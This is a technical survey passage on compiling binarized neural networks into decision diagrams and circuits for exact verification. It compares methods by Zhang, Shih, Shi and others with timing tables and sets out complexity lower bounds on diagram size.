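The layout of the filters explains why these SDDs are so small. Each position of the 2 × 2 filter combines four neighboring positions of the 3 × 3 filter, which cover a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The nine patches form a 3 × 3 grid, and neighboring patches share only a strip one pixel wide. Because the filters move in steps of two, the last three rows and columns of the image have no effect on the output, so the network uses at most 169 of the 256 pixels. Of these, 121 belong to just one patch.

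If the patches shared no pixels, a compiler could replace each node of the output neuron's OBDD, which has at most 57 nodes, with a copy of the diagram for the patch that the node tests. The result would have at most 57 times as many nodes as the largest patch diagram, which covers only 25 pixels. Once the diagram has tested all the pixels in a patch, only whether the patch's filter fired still affects the output. The real patches overlap, so the diagram also has to distinguish the values of some shared pixels, but only 48 pixels are shared. In a fully connected layer, by contrast, every neuron depends on every pixel, so no neuron's output is certain until late in the diagram, and the diagram needs separate nodes for different combinations of all the neurons' partial sums.

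Small filters also limit the work of compiling. By the level-by-level bound for real weights, a neuron with four inputs has at most 7 nodes. The second layer has nine such neurons, and the output neuron has at most 57 nodes, so the total is at most 9 · 7 + 57 = 120 nodes. Compiling them takes at most 360 conjunctions and disjunctions, whereas the single fully connected strict neuron above took 7,650.

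The weights also affect the size of the SDD. The two networks for digits 1 and 2 differ only in their random seed, but one SDD has more than six times as many nodes as the other. In the network for 0 and 1, Shi and colleagues found a block of pixels near the middle of the image that never affects the decision. Only one position of the second filter depends on these pixels, and the output neuron's compiled circuit does not depend on that position's result.

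With one filter per layer, as Shi and colleagues describe them, these networks have only 25 parameters, including biases. The study shows that a network with 256 input pixels can be compiled exactly when its architecture is local, but it does not show how quickly the SDDs grow when a layer has several filters, whose outputs all depend on the same pixels.

### Layers as relations

Zhang and colleagues compile strict BNNs with fully connected layers, so they cannot rely on local filters. Their tools, BDD4BNN (2021) and its extension BNNQuanalyst (2023), instead compile the network only for a chosen region of inputs, usually a Hamming ball around one image.

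The tools first build a diagram of the region. For a Hamming ball, this is the same kind of grid as for a neuron. The other kind of region fixes some pixels at their values in the image and leaves the rest free, and its diagram needs one decision node per fixed pixel. For the example network, take the ball of radius 1 around the input 0100. An input lies in the ball if at least three of ¬x1, x2, ¬x3 and ¬x4 are true, which gives a grid with six nodes and five inputs:

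| Input | h1 | h2 | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Next, the tool encodes the hidden layer as a relation between its inputs and outputs. It introduces a variable for each hidden neuron and builds a diagram that is true when the variable equals the neuron's output. It then conjoins these diagrams and the region. The resulting diagram has six variables, x1 to x4, h1 and h2, and five satisfying assignments, one for each row of the table.

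To find which hidden patterns can occur, the tool applies existential quantification to the input variables. Quantifying a variable x out of a function f gives a function that is true whenever f is true for x = 0 or for x = 1. Of the four patterns for (h1, h2), only 00 and 01 remain here, so the next layer's diagram only has to be correct on these reachable patterns. Zhang and colleagues call this step input propagation and repeat it after every hidden layer.

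In a deeper network, the tool must also connect each layer's relation to the next layer's. It does this with the relational product, which conjoins two relations and quantifies out the variables they share. For example, the product of "x leads to h" and "h leads to g" is "x leads to g". Each input in the region leads to exactly one pattern of hidden signals, so the final diagrams still count inputs correctly.

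For the output layer, the tool builds one diagram for each of the s classes. It first conjoins the reachable patterns of the last hidden layer with the class's s − 1 cardinality constraints. The example network has two classes, 1 and 0, so each has one constraint. Class 1 requires h1 + h2 ≥ 1, and (0, 1) is the only reachable pattern that satisfies this. The relational product with the hidden layer's relation then maps the pattern back to the inputs 0100 and 1100. Their diagram is "x2 and ¬x3 and ¬x4", with three nodes. The diagram for class 0 contains the other three inputs.

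Zhang and colleagues prefer one diagram per class to a single diagram with ten kinds of leaves because many questions concern only one class. For example, to count how many inputs in a region get a different label from the original image, the tool needs only the region's size and the diagram for the image's own class. Each diagram is 0 outside the region, regardless of the network's output there. A new image therefore needs a new compilation, whereas the SDDs for the USPS networks cover every possible image.

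For a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and ten classes, the output stage takes 90 conjunctions and ten relational products. Finding the reachable hidden patterns takes one quantification over all the input variables. The diagrams can grow large, however, and in the worst case quantification and the relational product can take time exponential in the number of variables. Zhang and colleagues report that both worked well in their experiments.

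### Conjunction by halves and reachable inputs

Zhang and colleagues split a layer's neurons into two halves, build a diagram for each half in the same way, and conjoin the two. For a layer of 100 neurons, this takes 99 conjunctions, and only the last one involves diagrams that cover 50 neurons each. Adding one neuron at a time to a growing diagram also takes 99 conjunctions, but 50 of them involve a diagram that already covers at least half the layer.

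Joining neurons by halves was between 2.3 and 4.0 times as fast as adding one neuron at a time in tests on two networks with 100 input pixels and ten classes. One network has hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, and the other has hidden layers of 100 and 50. The tests used balls of radius 2 to 4 around an image of a zero. On the larger network with radius 4, the time fell from 6,319 to 1,599 seconds. BDD4BNN also builds the output layer by halves, but BNNQuanalyst does not, because with only ten classes the extra conjunctions take more time than the smaller diagrams save.

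Input propagation matters much more. On the same two networks, every run without it either exceeded eight hours or ran out of the 256 GB of memory, even with 39 parallel workers. With it, a single worker finished in 0.4 to 604 seconds.

The variable order helps explain the gap. The tools place a layer's input variables before its output variables, so after the last input variable, the relation needs a separate node for every output pattern that can occur. For example, the second hidden layer of the larger network has 100 inputs and 50 outputs. Without propagation, its relation covers all 2^100 input patterns and may need up to 2^50 nodes at that level. A ball of radius 2 around a 100-pixel image contains only 5,051 images, so at most 5,051 patterns can reach any layer. A ball of radius 4 contains about 4.1 million, still far below 2^50.

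Zhang and colleagues also compiled some small networks over all possible inputs, and propagation did not always help. In a network with 36 inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons, nearly every hidden pattern is reachable, so computing the reachable set only added work. Propagation did help a network with 16 inputs and 25 neurons in the first hidden layer, since 2^16 inputs can produce at most 2^16 of the 2^25 patterns. When the first hidden layer had 64 neurons, the run without propagation timed out in the second layer, but the run with propagation finished in about a second on 39 workers.

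### Parallel construction

BDD4BNN uses one processor core and a library for decision diagrams called CUDD. Several threads can use CUDD only if each has its own table of nodes, so they cannot easily work on the same diagram. BNNQuanalyst can also use Sylvan, a library whose workers share one table. Zhang and colleagues tried parallel work at three levels:

- Sylvan splits a single operation, such as one conjunction, among workers. This helped with balls of radius 3 and 4, but adding more workers eventually made some runs slower because the workers had to wait for each other.
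- The tool also builds the two halves of a hidden layer at the same time, as well as the diagrams for different output classes. This usually made runs faster still, and on large networks and regions the time kept falling as workers were added.
- The tool also encodes all the layers at once. For this it has to give up input propagation, because a layer's reachable inputs are known only after the previous layer is finished. Zhang and colleagues expected a benefit when compiling over the full input space, where propagation matters less, but found none on the three small networks they tried.

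The table shows construction times in seconds when parallel operations are combined with parallel work inside layers. The first column lists the inputs, the hidden layers and the classes.

| Network | Region | CUDD, one core | Sylvan, 1 worker | Sylvan, 39 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:50:20:10 | radius 2 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 100:50:20:10 | radius 4 | 71.4 | 39.9 | 2.9 |
| 100:100:50:10 | radius 2 | 2.66 | 1.74 | 2.09 |
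| 100:100:50:10 | radius 4 | 1,599 | 604 | 36.8 |
| 36:15:10:10 | all inputs | 10,947 | 2,412 | 111 |

Going from 1 to 39 workers made the three long runs 14 to 22 times as fast. The machine has 20 physical cores that can each run two threads, so that hardware allows little further speedup. In the last row, Sylvan with 39 workers is almost 100 times as fast as CUDD, but a factor of 4.5 comes from switching to Sylvan with a single worker. The two short runs took longer with 39 workers than with one.

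Running the relational products for different classes in parallel did not shorten the overall time, and neither did building the diagram for a single class by halves in parallel. Zhang and colleagues suggest that building by halves did not help because it needs extra conjunctions with the diagram of reachable patterns, which can be very large by the time the tool reaches the output layer.

### Changing the region without starting over

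A user may want to know how far an image can change before more than, say, 3% of the inputs in the ball get a different label. Finding this distance requires trying several radii, and Zhang and colleagues reuse earlier computations when they change the radius.

Shrinking the ball takes little computation. The class diagrams for the larger ball are already correct on every input in the smaller one, so the tool conjoins each of them with the smaller ball's diagram without recompiling the neurons.

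To increase the radius from r to r + 1, the tool compiles the network only for the inputs at distance exactly r + 1. It selects these inputs by combining two cardinality constraints, "at most r + 1 differences" and "at least r + 1 differences", with "and". It then joins each class's new diagram to its old one with "or". In the example, increasing the radius around 0100 from 1 to 2 adds six inputs, and the network outputs 1 on four of them. The class-1 diagram then covers 6 of the 11 inputs within distance 2.

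Reusing the old diagrams saves little work when the ball grows, because most of the larger ball is new. For a 100-pixel image, the ball of radius 3 contains 166,751 images. Increasing the radius from 2 to 3 means compiling the network for the 161,700 of them (97%) that lie in the outer shell.

The example also shows why the tool increases the radius one step at a time. Within radius 1 of 0100, 3 of 5 inputs (60%) get a different label from 0100. Within radius 2, 5 of 11 (45%) do. Zhang and colleagues note that the share of changed labels can fall as the ball grows, so a search that skips radii could miss the point where the share first exceeds the limit. They call the radius that the search returns only locally maximal, since a larger ball may satisfy the limit again.

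## Building the diagram with a SAT solver: learning from queries and recorded search

The constructions above combine the diagrams of single neurons. Two other methods start from one logical formula for the whole network. In the first, a SAT solver searches for an input on which a draft diagram and the network differ, and a learning algorithm corrects the draft, until no such input remains. In the second, an exhaustive solver goes through all solutions of the formula while a program records the search as a circuit.

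### The network as a list of clauses

SAT solvers usually expect a formula in CNF. A cardinality constraint needs an enormous CNF if the clauses contain only its own literals. For example, "at least 32 of 64 literals are true" means that every set of 33 literals contains a true one, which takes about 1.8 · 10^18 clauses. Auxiliary variables for intermediate results avoid this. One option is to add a variable for each node of the neuron's grid. If node R tests x and leads to C1 when x is 1 and to C0 when x is 0, then R's variable must equal the variable of the child that x selects. Five short clauses express this, though the fifth follows from the other four. The constraint on 64 literals then takes 32 · 33 = 1,056 nodes and 5,280 clauses.

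This technique, the Tseitin transformation, works for any circuit, so a program can also translate a finished OBDD into clauses and use a SAT solver to check whether the OBDD's output ever differs from the network's.

### Learning a diagram from counterexamples

Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019), in *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning*, built a compiler around that question. They adapted a method that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning finite automata. A master's thesis, Shih (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers*, describes the algorithm in full. It starts from a trivial OBDD and a chosen region of inputs, such as a Hamming ball, and uses two kinds of query:

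- A membership query runs the network on one input and returns the output.
- An equivalence query checks whether the current OBDD agrees with the network on the whole region. The program joins the clauses for the network, the OBDD and the region, and adds the condition that the two outputs differ. If the SAT solver finds a solution, the input bits in it are a counterexample. If it finds none, the OBDD is correct on the region and the algorithm stops.

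A counterexample shows that the OBDD sends two partial inputs to the same node although the network can give them different outputs when they are completed with the same ending. Suppose the current OBDD for the example network computes "x2 and ¬x3 and ¬x4". This is correct on all five inputs within distance 1 of 0100, but not on all inputs within distance 2, where the solver might return 1110. The network outputs 1 on this input and the OBDD outputs 0. The OBDD does not test x1, so it sends inputs that begin with 0 and inputs that begin with 1 to the same node. A membership query on 0110 returns 0, so the ending 110 gives different outputs after x1 = 0 and after x1 = 1. The algorithm therefore has to split that node, and then runs the next equivalence query on the refined OBDD.

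For an OBDD with n nodes over m variables, the algorithm needs n equivalence queries and 6n² + n·log m membership queries. An OBDD with 509 nodes takes 509 runs of the SAT solver and about 1.6 million runs of the network. One with 2,202 nodes takes about 29 million runs of the network.

Each split reflects a difference in the network's behavior, so the learned OBDD never has more nodes than the reduced OBDD of the whole network for the same variable order. The drafts are even smaller, while a method that conjoins diagrams may produce intermediate results larger than the final one. If the user later wants a larger region, the algorithm can continue from the existing OBDD.

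The guarantee covers only the chosen region. The learned OBDD may output anything outside that region, so a program that counts misclassified inputs must first conjoin the OBDD with the diagram of the region.

### What the learning method could compile

Shih tested the method on two networks that tell handwritten zeros from eights. One was a strict BNN with 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs, and its test accuracy was 94%. The other was a step-activation network on 16 × 16 images, with the same small filters as the USPS networks in the previous section, and its test accuracy was 97%. The BNN's formula had 10,664 variables and 41,553 clauses, which a preprocessor reduced to 3,438 and 23,254.

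Each run had one hour on one processor. The regions were balls around an image of a zero, an image of an eight and a drawing of a smile.

| Network | Image | Radius | Inputs in the ball | OBDD nodes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN, 64 inputs | zero | 5 | 8.3 million | none (one leaf) | 2 |
| BNN, 64 inputs | zero | 6 | 83 million | 509 | 403 |
| BNN, 64 inputs | zero | 7 | 704 million | 2,202 | 2,166 |
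| BNN, 64 inputs | smile | 4 | 679,121 | 6,048 | 3,336 |
| Filters, 256 inputs | zero | 6 | 378 billion | 1,469 | 450 |
| Filters, 256 inputs | eight | 6 | 378 billion | 3,345 | 3,486 |
| Filters, 256 inputs | smile | 5 | 9.0 billion | 3,269 | 1,661 |

The running time depends much more on the size of the OBDD than on the size of the ball. The runs in the table took about 0.3 to 1.0 seconds per node, except for the run that ended with a single leaf. The SAT solver took most of the time, and membership queries became a second bottleneck as the OBDDs grew. The smile was the hardest image for both networks. Shih suggests this is because the networks' behavior has less structure around an image unlike anything in the training data.

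The fully connected BNN was the harder of the two to compile, so Shih shrank its images to 8 × 8 pixels. At that size, the method compiled a network with filters, and the result covered all 2^64 possible inputs.

Zhang and colleagues compared these results with their own method, which builds the diagram block by block. They first noted that BNNQuanalyst needed about 2 seconds for a larger network with 64 inputs, compared with the 403 seconds above. They then ran both methods on Shih's BNN, their own on one processor core:

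| Image | Radius | Learning, seconds | Block by block, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 6 | 436.7 | under 0.01 |
| zero | 7 | 2,210 | 0.01 |
| eight | 7 | 3,231 | 0.03 |
| smile | 5 | 25,645 | 0.09 |
| smile | 6 | over 8 hours | 0.25 |

The two methods return different diagrams. For the zero with radius 6, BNNQuanalyst's diagram has 718 nodes and the learned one has 509, because BNNQuanalyst's must be 0 everywhere outside the ball.

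The gap of four to five orders of magnitude leaves little doubt that the block method suits this network better, but the network's narrow hidden layer favors that method. Its five neurons have at most 32 output patterns, so the relation between the layers stays small. The learning method benefits from the narrow layer only through easier SAT calls, and it still needs one call for every node. The gap might be smaller on wider layers, but the SAT calls would be harder there too.

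Learning remains the more general method. It needs only a runnable network and a CNF encoding of it, so it also handles step-activation networks with real weights.

### Recording an exhaustive search

An exact model counter uses a search similar to a SAT solver's, but continues past the first solution until it has covered all of them. It sets a variable to 1, simplifies the formula, counts the solutions of the result, and does the same for the value 0. If the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, it counts each group separately and multiplies the results. It also stores the counts of subformulas in case they come up again.

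Writing down these steps produces a d-DNNF. Each choice of a variable x becomes an "if x, then this part, else that part" gate, each split into separate groups becomes a decomposable and-gate, and each reused subformula becomes a shared part of the circuit. The running example in Lagniez and Lonca (2025), *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing*, shows all three. Its clauses are "a or b", "¬a or ¬b", "c or d or a" and "c or d or b". Setting a to 1 leaves the two independent conditions ¬b and "c or d", and setting a to 0 leaves b and "c or d". The circuit stores "c or d" once. That condition has three solutions, so the whole formula has 3 + 3 = 6.

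c2d, Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD all compile in this way. Their circuits are decision-DNNFs, which are d-DNNFs whose or-gates all come from choices of a single variable. Unlike an OBDD, a decision-DNNF may test the variables in a different order on each branch.

### Auxiliary variables and the count

A compiler of this kind counts solutions over all the variables of the formula, including the auxiliary ones. The count still equals the number of inputs on which the network outputs 1 if the inputs fix every auxiliary variable. For the example network, the formula can have the variables x1 to x4, h1 and h2 and the condition "h1 or h2". If its clauses make h1 true exactly when x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 3, and define h2 by its own condition in the same way, each input allows only one setting of h1 and h2. The formula then has 8 solutions, one for each input on which the network outputs 1.

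For a satisfiability question, weaker clauses are enough. They let h1 be true only if the sum is at least 3, but h1 may also be false in that case. A model counter would overcount with these clauses. On 1110 and 1101, where both neurons can fire, three settings of h1 and h2 satisfy "h1 or h2". The other six satisfying inputs have one setting each, so the count would be 6 + 2 · 3 = 12 instead of 8.

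Preprocessing can cause similar errors. A common step, variable elimination, removes a variable and keeps only what the formula implies about the others. Lagniez and Lonca show that this can lose solutions. For example, eliminating both variables of "a or b" leaves "true", from which no program can recover the three original solutions. Eliminating a variable whose value the others determine is harmless, because every solution of the smaller formula extends to exactly one solution of the original. Shih's preprocessor guaranteed only that the smaller formula relates the inputs to the output correctly. This is enough for an equivalence query, but a model counter might return the wrong number for such a formula.

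Counting works with the auxiliary variables in the circuit, but explanations of decisions should mention only the network's inputs. Replacing every auxiliary literal in a d-DNNF with "true" leaves a circuit that is true on the right inputs. However, Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, warn that removing the variables could destroy determinism, because two branches that differed only in an auxiliary variable might both be true on the same input.

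This cannot happen if the inputs fix the auxiliary variables and the compiler has pruned all unsatisfiable gates. If both branches of an or-gate became true on the same input, each branch would have its own setting of the auxiliary variables, and the settings would differ because the original gate was deterministic. The rest of the circuit could extend either setting to a full solution, so the input would have two solutions, which contradicts the assumption that it fixes the auxiliary variables.

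### A network compiled without auxiliary variables

Bertossi and León avoid the problem by using no auxiliary variables. To compute explanation scores, they compile a network that predicts from census data whether house prices in a Californian block are above average. It has 13 binary inputs, 13 hidden neurons and one output. For each neuron, they build formulas for "at least t of the first k literals are true" from the formulas for k − 1 literals, as in the grid. Without variables for the intermediate results, they have to substitute the first layer's formulas into the output neuron's. They convert the formulas to CNF and simplify them with a SAT solver along the way, because otherwise the formulas can grow exponentially.

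The final CNF has 2,391 clauses and took 1.3 hours to build. The PySDD library, which is not one of the search-based compilers above, then compiled the clauses into an SDD. This took 0.83 seconds, including the conversion to a d-DNNF with 18,671 nodes. The upper bound on the time for this step is exponential only in the formula's treewidth, which measures how far the links between variables are from forming a tree. Here the treewidth is 12, the maximum for 13 variables, so the bound is no better than one that is exponential in the number of inputs.

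These figures reflect the compilation route more than the function. A reduced OBDD over 13 variables has at most 1,277 decision nodes, which is under 4,000 gates as a circuit. Part of the difference probably comes from the last conversion, which adds gates so that both sides of every or-gate contain the same variables. The network also has only 8,192 possible inputs, so a program could run it on all of them and merge equal parts of the resulting decision tree in far less than 1.3 hours. The experiment shows that the steps work together, but it gives no timing for a network with too many possible inputs to enumerate.

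Zhang and colleagues also found that formulas without auxiliary variables can be very large. For a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, they converted a diagram with 363,343 nodes into a CNF over the 100 inputs alone. The CNF had 68.6 million clauses, whereas an encoding with auxiliary variables and five clauses per node would have about 1.8 million.

Keeping the auxiliary variables did not make the opposite conversion, from formula to OBDD, feasible. They tried to build OBDDs for four networks with 100 or 784 inputs by conjoining the clauses of each network's formula. All 12 runs exceeded eight hours, while the block method finished the same tasks in 0.3 to 1,773 seconds. The formula for the network just mentioned has about 338,000 variables, and an OBDD built this way has to include all of them. The search-based compilers work differently, so this failure does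 not show how they would perform.

### Newer compilers

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF*, split a formula into many mutually exclusive cases and compile them on different machines. Each machine runs d4 and keeps its finished circuits in its own memory, so the whole circuit can be larger than any one machine's memory. An or-gate joins the pieces, and it is deterministic because the cases exclude each other. On benchmarks from the 2025 Model Counting Competition, with a limit of 900 seconds, d4 alone compiled 76 formulas and the distributed compiler with 127 workers compiled 113. With a single worker it compiled only 69, because splitting the formula and coordinating the work take time.

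Lagniez and Lonca identify which simplifications can be applied to a formula before compilation while still allowing a program to list, sample or look up solutions of the original formula. They report large speedups for such queries with d4.

Neither result was measured on BNNs, and totals over mixed benchmarks are a poor guide to how the compilers perform on BNNs. The compilers benefit when a formula soon splits into independent groups of clauses. In a fully connected layer, every neuron depends on every input, so the neurons' clauses stay linked until the search has set most of the inputs or made many neurons constant. Networks with small filters should suit these compilers better.

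### Certifying the result

An exact method can still return a wrong diagram if its program has a bug. The learning method has a built-in check: it stops only when the SAT solver finds that the OBDD and the network's formula agree on every input in the region. The same check works for a diagram from any other compiler. For the diagram with 363,343 nodes, the query would combine 1.8 million clauses for the diagram with about 600,000 for the network and the region, and might take a long time to solve. Many SAT solvers can write a proof when they find that no solution exists. A separate, simpler program can verify the proof, so the user does not have to trust the solver.

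A compiler could instead log its own steps as a proof. Berkholz and Micun study proofs in which every line is an OBDD, an SDD or a structured d-DNNF. A line can restate a clause or conjoin two earlier lines, and a checker can verify either step in polynomial time. Berkholz and Micun use these proofs to show that a formula is unsatisfiable, but a proof that starts from all the clauses and uses only conjunctions also shows that its last line is equivalent to the formula. Plain d-DNNFs do not work here, because checking that one is the conjunction of two others can be as hard as showing that a formula is unsatisfiable.

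The output of a search-based compiler therefore needs a different certificate, which must show that the circuit has no wrong solutions and omits no correct ones. Checking for wrong solutions is easy. For each clause, a program sets all the clause's literals to false in the circuit and tests in one pass whether a solution remains. Ruling out missing solutions is harder for a general formula.

For a network, counting the circuit's solutions shows whether any are missing. If the inputs determine the auxiliary variables and the formula does not fix the output to one value, the formula has exactly one solution per input, or 2^n in total. A circuit with no wrong solutions and a count of 2^n therefore has them all. Over a Hamming ball, the count must equal the size of the ball. The check takes time proportional to the number of clauses times the size of the circuit. It requires the circuit to be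 decomposable and deterministic, which a program can easily confirm for a decision-DNNF. After the check, setting the output variable to 1 gives the circuit for that class.

All these certificates compare the diagram with a formula, so the user still has to trust the program that wrote the formula. If that program rounds a batch normalization threshold incorrectly or uses the wrong rule for ties between classes, the certificates will not reveal the error. Running the deployed network can. For the smaller regions, Shih ran through every input and confirmed that the OBDD was correct. For larger ones, a program can compare the diagram's outputs with the network's on random inputs, which will find frequent errors but may miss rare ones.

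## Why the compiled network can become too large

The reduced OBDD for a fixed variable order is unique, so every correct compiler that uses this order produces the same diagram. If that diagram has 10^15 nodes, a faster algorithm cannot make it smaller. A compiler can also fail on a network whose final diagram is small, because the intermediate diagrams are much larger.

### Counting the nodes on each level

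We can bound the size of the final diagram for a strict BNN by bounding the number of nodes at each level. After the diagram has read the first i of n inputs, the network's output depends only on the unread inputs and, for each of the m neurons in the first layer, the number of read inputs that agreed with that neuron's weights. Each of these counts is a whole number from 0 to i, so there are at most (i + 1)^m combinations of counts. There are also only 2^i ways to set i inputs. Two settings that give the same counts leave the same function of the unread inputs, and a reduced OBDD stores this function once. The level that tests the next input therefore has at most min(2^i, (i + 1)^m) nodes.

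The unread inputs give another limit. If r inputs remain, a neuron may have reached its threshold already, may be unable to reach it, or may need between 1 and r more agreements. These are r + 2 cases per neuron, so the level has at most (r + 2)^m nodes. Taking the smallest of the three limits at every level and adding them up gives the following totals for a network with 64 inputs and one output:

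| Neurons in the first layer | Decision nodes, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,119 |
| 2 | 25,025 |
| 5 | 451 million |
| 10 | 7.6 · 10^13 |
| any function of 64 inputs | 5.8 · 10^17 |

The calculation does not depend on the number of later layers, because they receive only the m signals of the first layer, which are determined by the counts and the unread inputs. Later layers can make two different combinations of counts equivalent, which shrinks the diagram, but they cannot distinguish partial inputs that have the same counts.

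No level has more than ((n + 3)/2)^m nodes, where n is the number of inputs and m is the width of the first layer. For a fixed m, this bound grows polynomially with n, but doubling m squares it. The bound therefore guarantees a manageable diagram only when the first layer is narrow, although the actual diagram for a wide layer may still be small.

### What the variable order changes

The counts also explain why the example network needs six nodes in the order x1, x2, x3, x4 but nine in the order x1, x3, x2, x4. Its hidden neurons h1 and h2 have equal weights on x1 and x2 and opposite weights on x3 and x4.

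| First two inputs | Possible counts for (h1, h2) | Nodes per level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 6 |
| x1, x3 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) | 1, 2, 4, 2 | 9 |

Once x1 and x2 have been tested, the two counts are always equal. Two of the three possible combinations of counts already settle the output, so only one node has to test x3. Once x1 and x3 have been tested, the four possible combinations leave four different functions: "x2 or x4", "x2 or ¬x4", "x2 and x4", and "x2 and ¬x4".

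It helps to read inputs together if the neurons weight them alike, but few inputs match in a wide layer. Ten neurons allow 512 different patterns of weights, even if we treat a pattern and its negation as the same, so a network with 64 inputs may have no two that match.

For other functions, the order decides whether compilation is possible. An OBDD that checks whether the two bits in each of ten pairs are equal has 30 nodes if the order puts the two bits of each pair next to each other. It has 3,069 nodes if the first bits of all the pairs come before the second bits, and each additional pair roughly doubles this number. Zhang and colleagues note that finding the best order is NP-hard. Their tools read the pixels row by row from left to right, so another order might give smaller diagrams than the ones they report.

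### What SDDs gain

SDDs can avoid some of these blow-ups, as Simone Bova proved in 2016 in a result that Shi and colleagues cite. *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (Capelli, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the disadvantages of SDDs. A function's canonical SDD can be exponentially larger than its smallest SDD. The conjunction of two small canonical SDDs can also become exponentially larger when the compiler makes it canonical, and a compiler that joins neurons one after another performs this kind of conjunction. An OBDD compiler can shrink every intermediate result to the smallest diagram for its variable order, but an SDD compiler has no such guarantee.

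Capelli and colleagues propose tree decision diagrams (TDDs) to restore the guarantee. A TDD sorts the assignments to each group of variables into classes, and it defines the classes of a larger group as sets of pairs of classes from its two halves. For the example network, the classes for x1 and x2 are "both are 1" and "exactly one is 1", and those for x3 and x4 are "equal" and "different". The network outputs 1 for three pairs: "both are 1" with "equal", "both are 1" with "different", and "exactly one is 1" with "equal". Like OBDDs, TDDs have a canonical form that is the smallest for its variable tree, and a conjunction of two canonical TDDs can be made canonical efficiently.

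Capelli and colleagues prove that TDDs stay small for formulas of low treewidth, whereas OBDDs sometimes do not. This result does not cover fully connected layers, because they have high treewidth. The counting bound looks much the same for a TDD, because a group of j inputs can still produce up to min(2^j, (j + 1)^m) combinations of counts. Networks with small filters are more promising for compilation into TDDs.

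### Why no compiler can always succeed

A clause is a cardinality constraint with threshold 1, and a conjunction of M clauses is a cardinality constraint with threshold M. If neurons may give some of their inputs weight 0, a network with M hidden neurons and one output neuron can compute any CNF with M clauses. A compiler that always produced a decomposable circuit in polynomial time would therefore solve satisfiability in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

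Some networks probably have no small decomposable circuit, however long we search for one. There are about (4/3)·n³ clauses with three literals over n variables. We can build one network that contains all of them and give each clause an extra input, a switch that makes the clause true when the switch is off. By setting the switches, we can turn the network into any formula made of such clauses. If the network had a decomposable circuit of polynomial size, we could set the switches in the circuit and test satisfiability in one pass. The same circuit would work for every such formula over n variables, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP that most theorists believe to be distinct.

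Strict BNNs have no zero weights, so every neuron in the first layer reads every input. The argument still works if each variable gets two inputs. Weights of +1 and −1 on these inputs cancel as long as the inputs are equal, so the variable has no effect on the neuron. If the neuron should depend on the variable, both inputs get the same weight. For the clause "a or ¬b" in a formula with a third variable c, the weights are +1, +1 for a, −1, −1 for b, and +1, −1 for c. The sum is −4 if a is false and b is true, and 0 or 4 otherwise, so the neuron computes the clause if it fires when the sum is at least 0.

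The network must also reject inputs in which the two values in a pair differ. A neuron with weights +1, −1 on every pair fires when the differences within the pairs add up to at least 0. A neuron with the opposite weights fires when they add up to at most 0, so both fire only if the total is exactly 0. Each pair also gets two more such neurons, with the weights of that pair reversed. If the total is 0 with and without the reversal, the difference within that pair must be 0. For V variables this takes 2V + 2 hidden neurons. The output neuron fires only when all hidden neurons do.

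The resulting strict BNN outputs 1 on exactly one input for each solution of the formula, so satisfiability and counting are as hard for strict BNNs with one hidden layer as for arbitrary formulas.

For OBDDs, we can prove a lower bound without any assumption about complexity classes. Consider a network over n variables with a switch for each pair that, when on, requires the two variables to be equal. Each switch needs two clauses, and the strict version of this network has n(n + 1) inputs and 2n² + 2 hidden neurons. For any order of the inputs, we can pair the first n/2 variables read with the remaining n/2, turn on the switches for these pairs, and turn off all the others. Fixing inputs never enlarges an OBDD, and the diagram that remains needs a different node for each of the 2^(n/2) assignments to the first n/2 variables, because each assignment requires different values for the rest.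 The original OBDD therefore has at least 2^(n/2) nodes in every variable order.

With n = 100, this network has 20,002 hidden neurons, and every OBDD that represents it has more than 10^15 nodes. Cutting the variable tree of an SDD in a similar way gives a lower bound on its size that grows like 2^(n/3). The argument does not cover d-DNNFs without a fixed variable tree. For networks with step activations, a lower bound cited by Chubarian and Turán shows that even a single neuron can have no small OBDD.

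Networks trained on data need not resemble these constructions, so only measurements can show how large their diagrams are.

### Compiling over the full input space

Zhang and colleagues used BDD4BNN to compile five networks over all possible inputs, on one processor core with an eight-hour limit. The networks classify MNIST images of handwritten digits, which the researchers shrank to between 3 × 3 and 8 × 8 black-or-white pixels. The last column gives the number of nodes that the decision diagram library held for all ten classes.

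| Network | Test accuracy | Seconds | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:20:10 | 12% | about 0 | 288 |
| 16:32:10 | 29% | 0.78 | 18,864 |
| 16:64:32:10 | 25% | 28 | 17,636 |
| 36:15:10:10 | 27% | 10,925 | 152.8 million |
| 64:10:10 | 49% | over 28,800 | unknown |

None of these networks is good enough to use. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, and even the most accurate network gets half of the digits wrong. That network could not be compiled in time. It has ten neurons in the first layer, for which the counting bound is 7.6 · 10^13 nodes per class.

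The size of the final diagram can be a poor measure of the work needed to compile it. Of the two networks with 16 inputs, the wider and deeper one took 36 times as long to compile, but its final diagram is slightly smaller. No function of 16 inputs needs more than 8,445 nodes, so the extra time must have gone into intermediate diagrams, which contain variables for the hidden neurons as well as the inputs. Even in the example network, the relation between the inputs and the two hidden neurons takes 15 nodes, compared with 6 for the final diagram.

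With 36 inputs, the size of the final diagrams is itself a problem. When Zhang and colleagues compiled the 36:15:10:10 network again with BNNQuanalyst, the final diagrams for the ten classes had 153.4 million nodes in total. The counting bound does not help here, because with 15 neurons it is never lower than the 4.3 billion nodes that an arbitrary function of 36 inputs may need. The average class diagram has about 15 million nodes, which is far below that limit but still very large.

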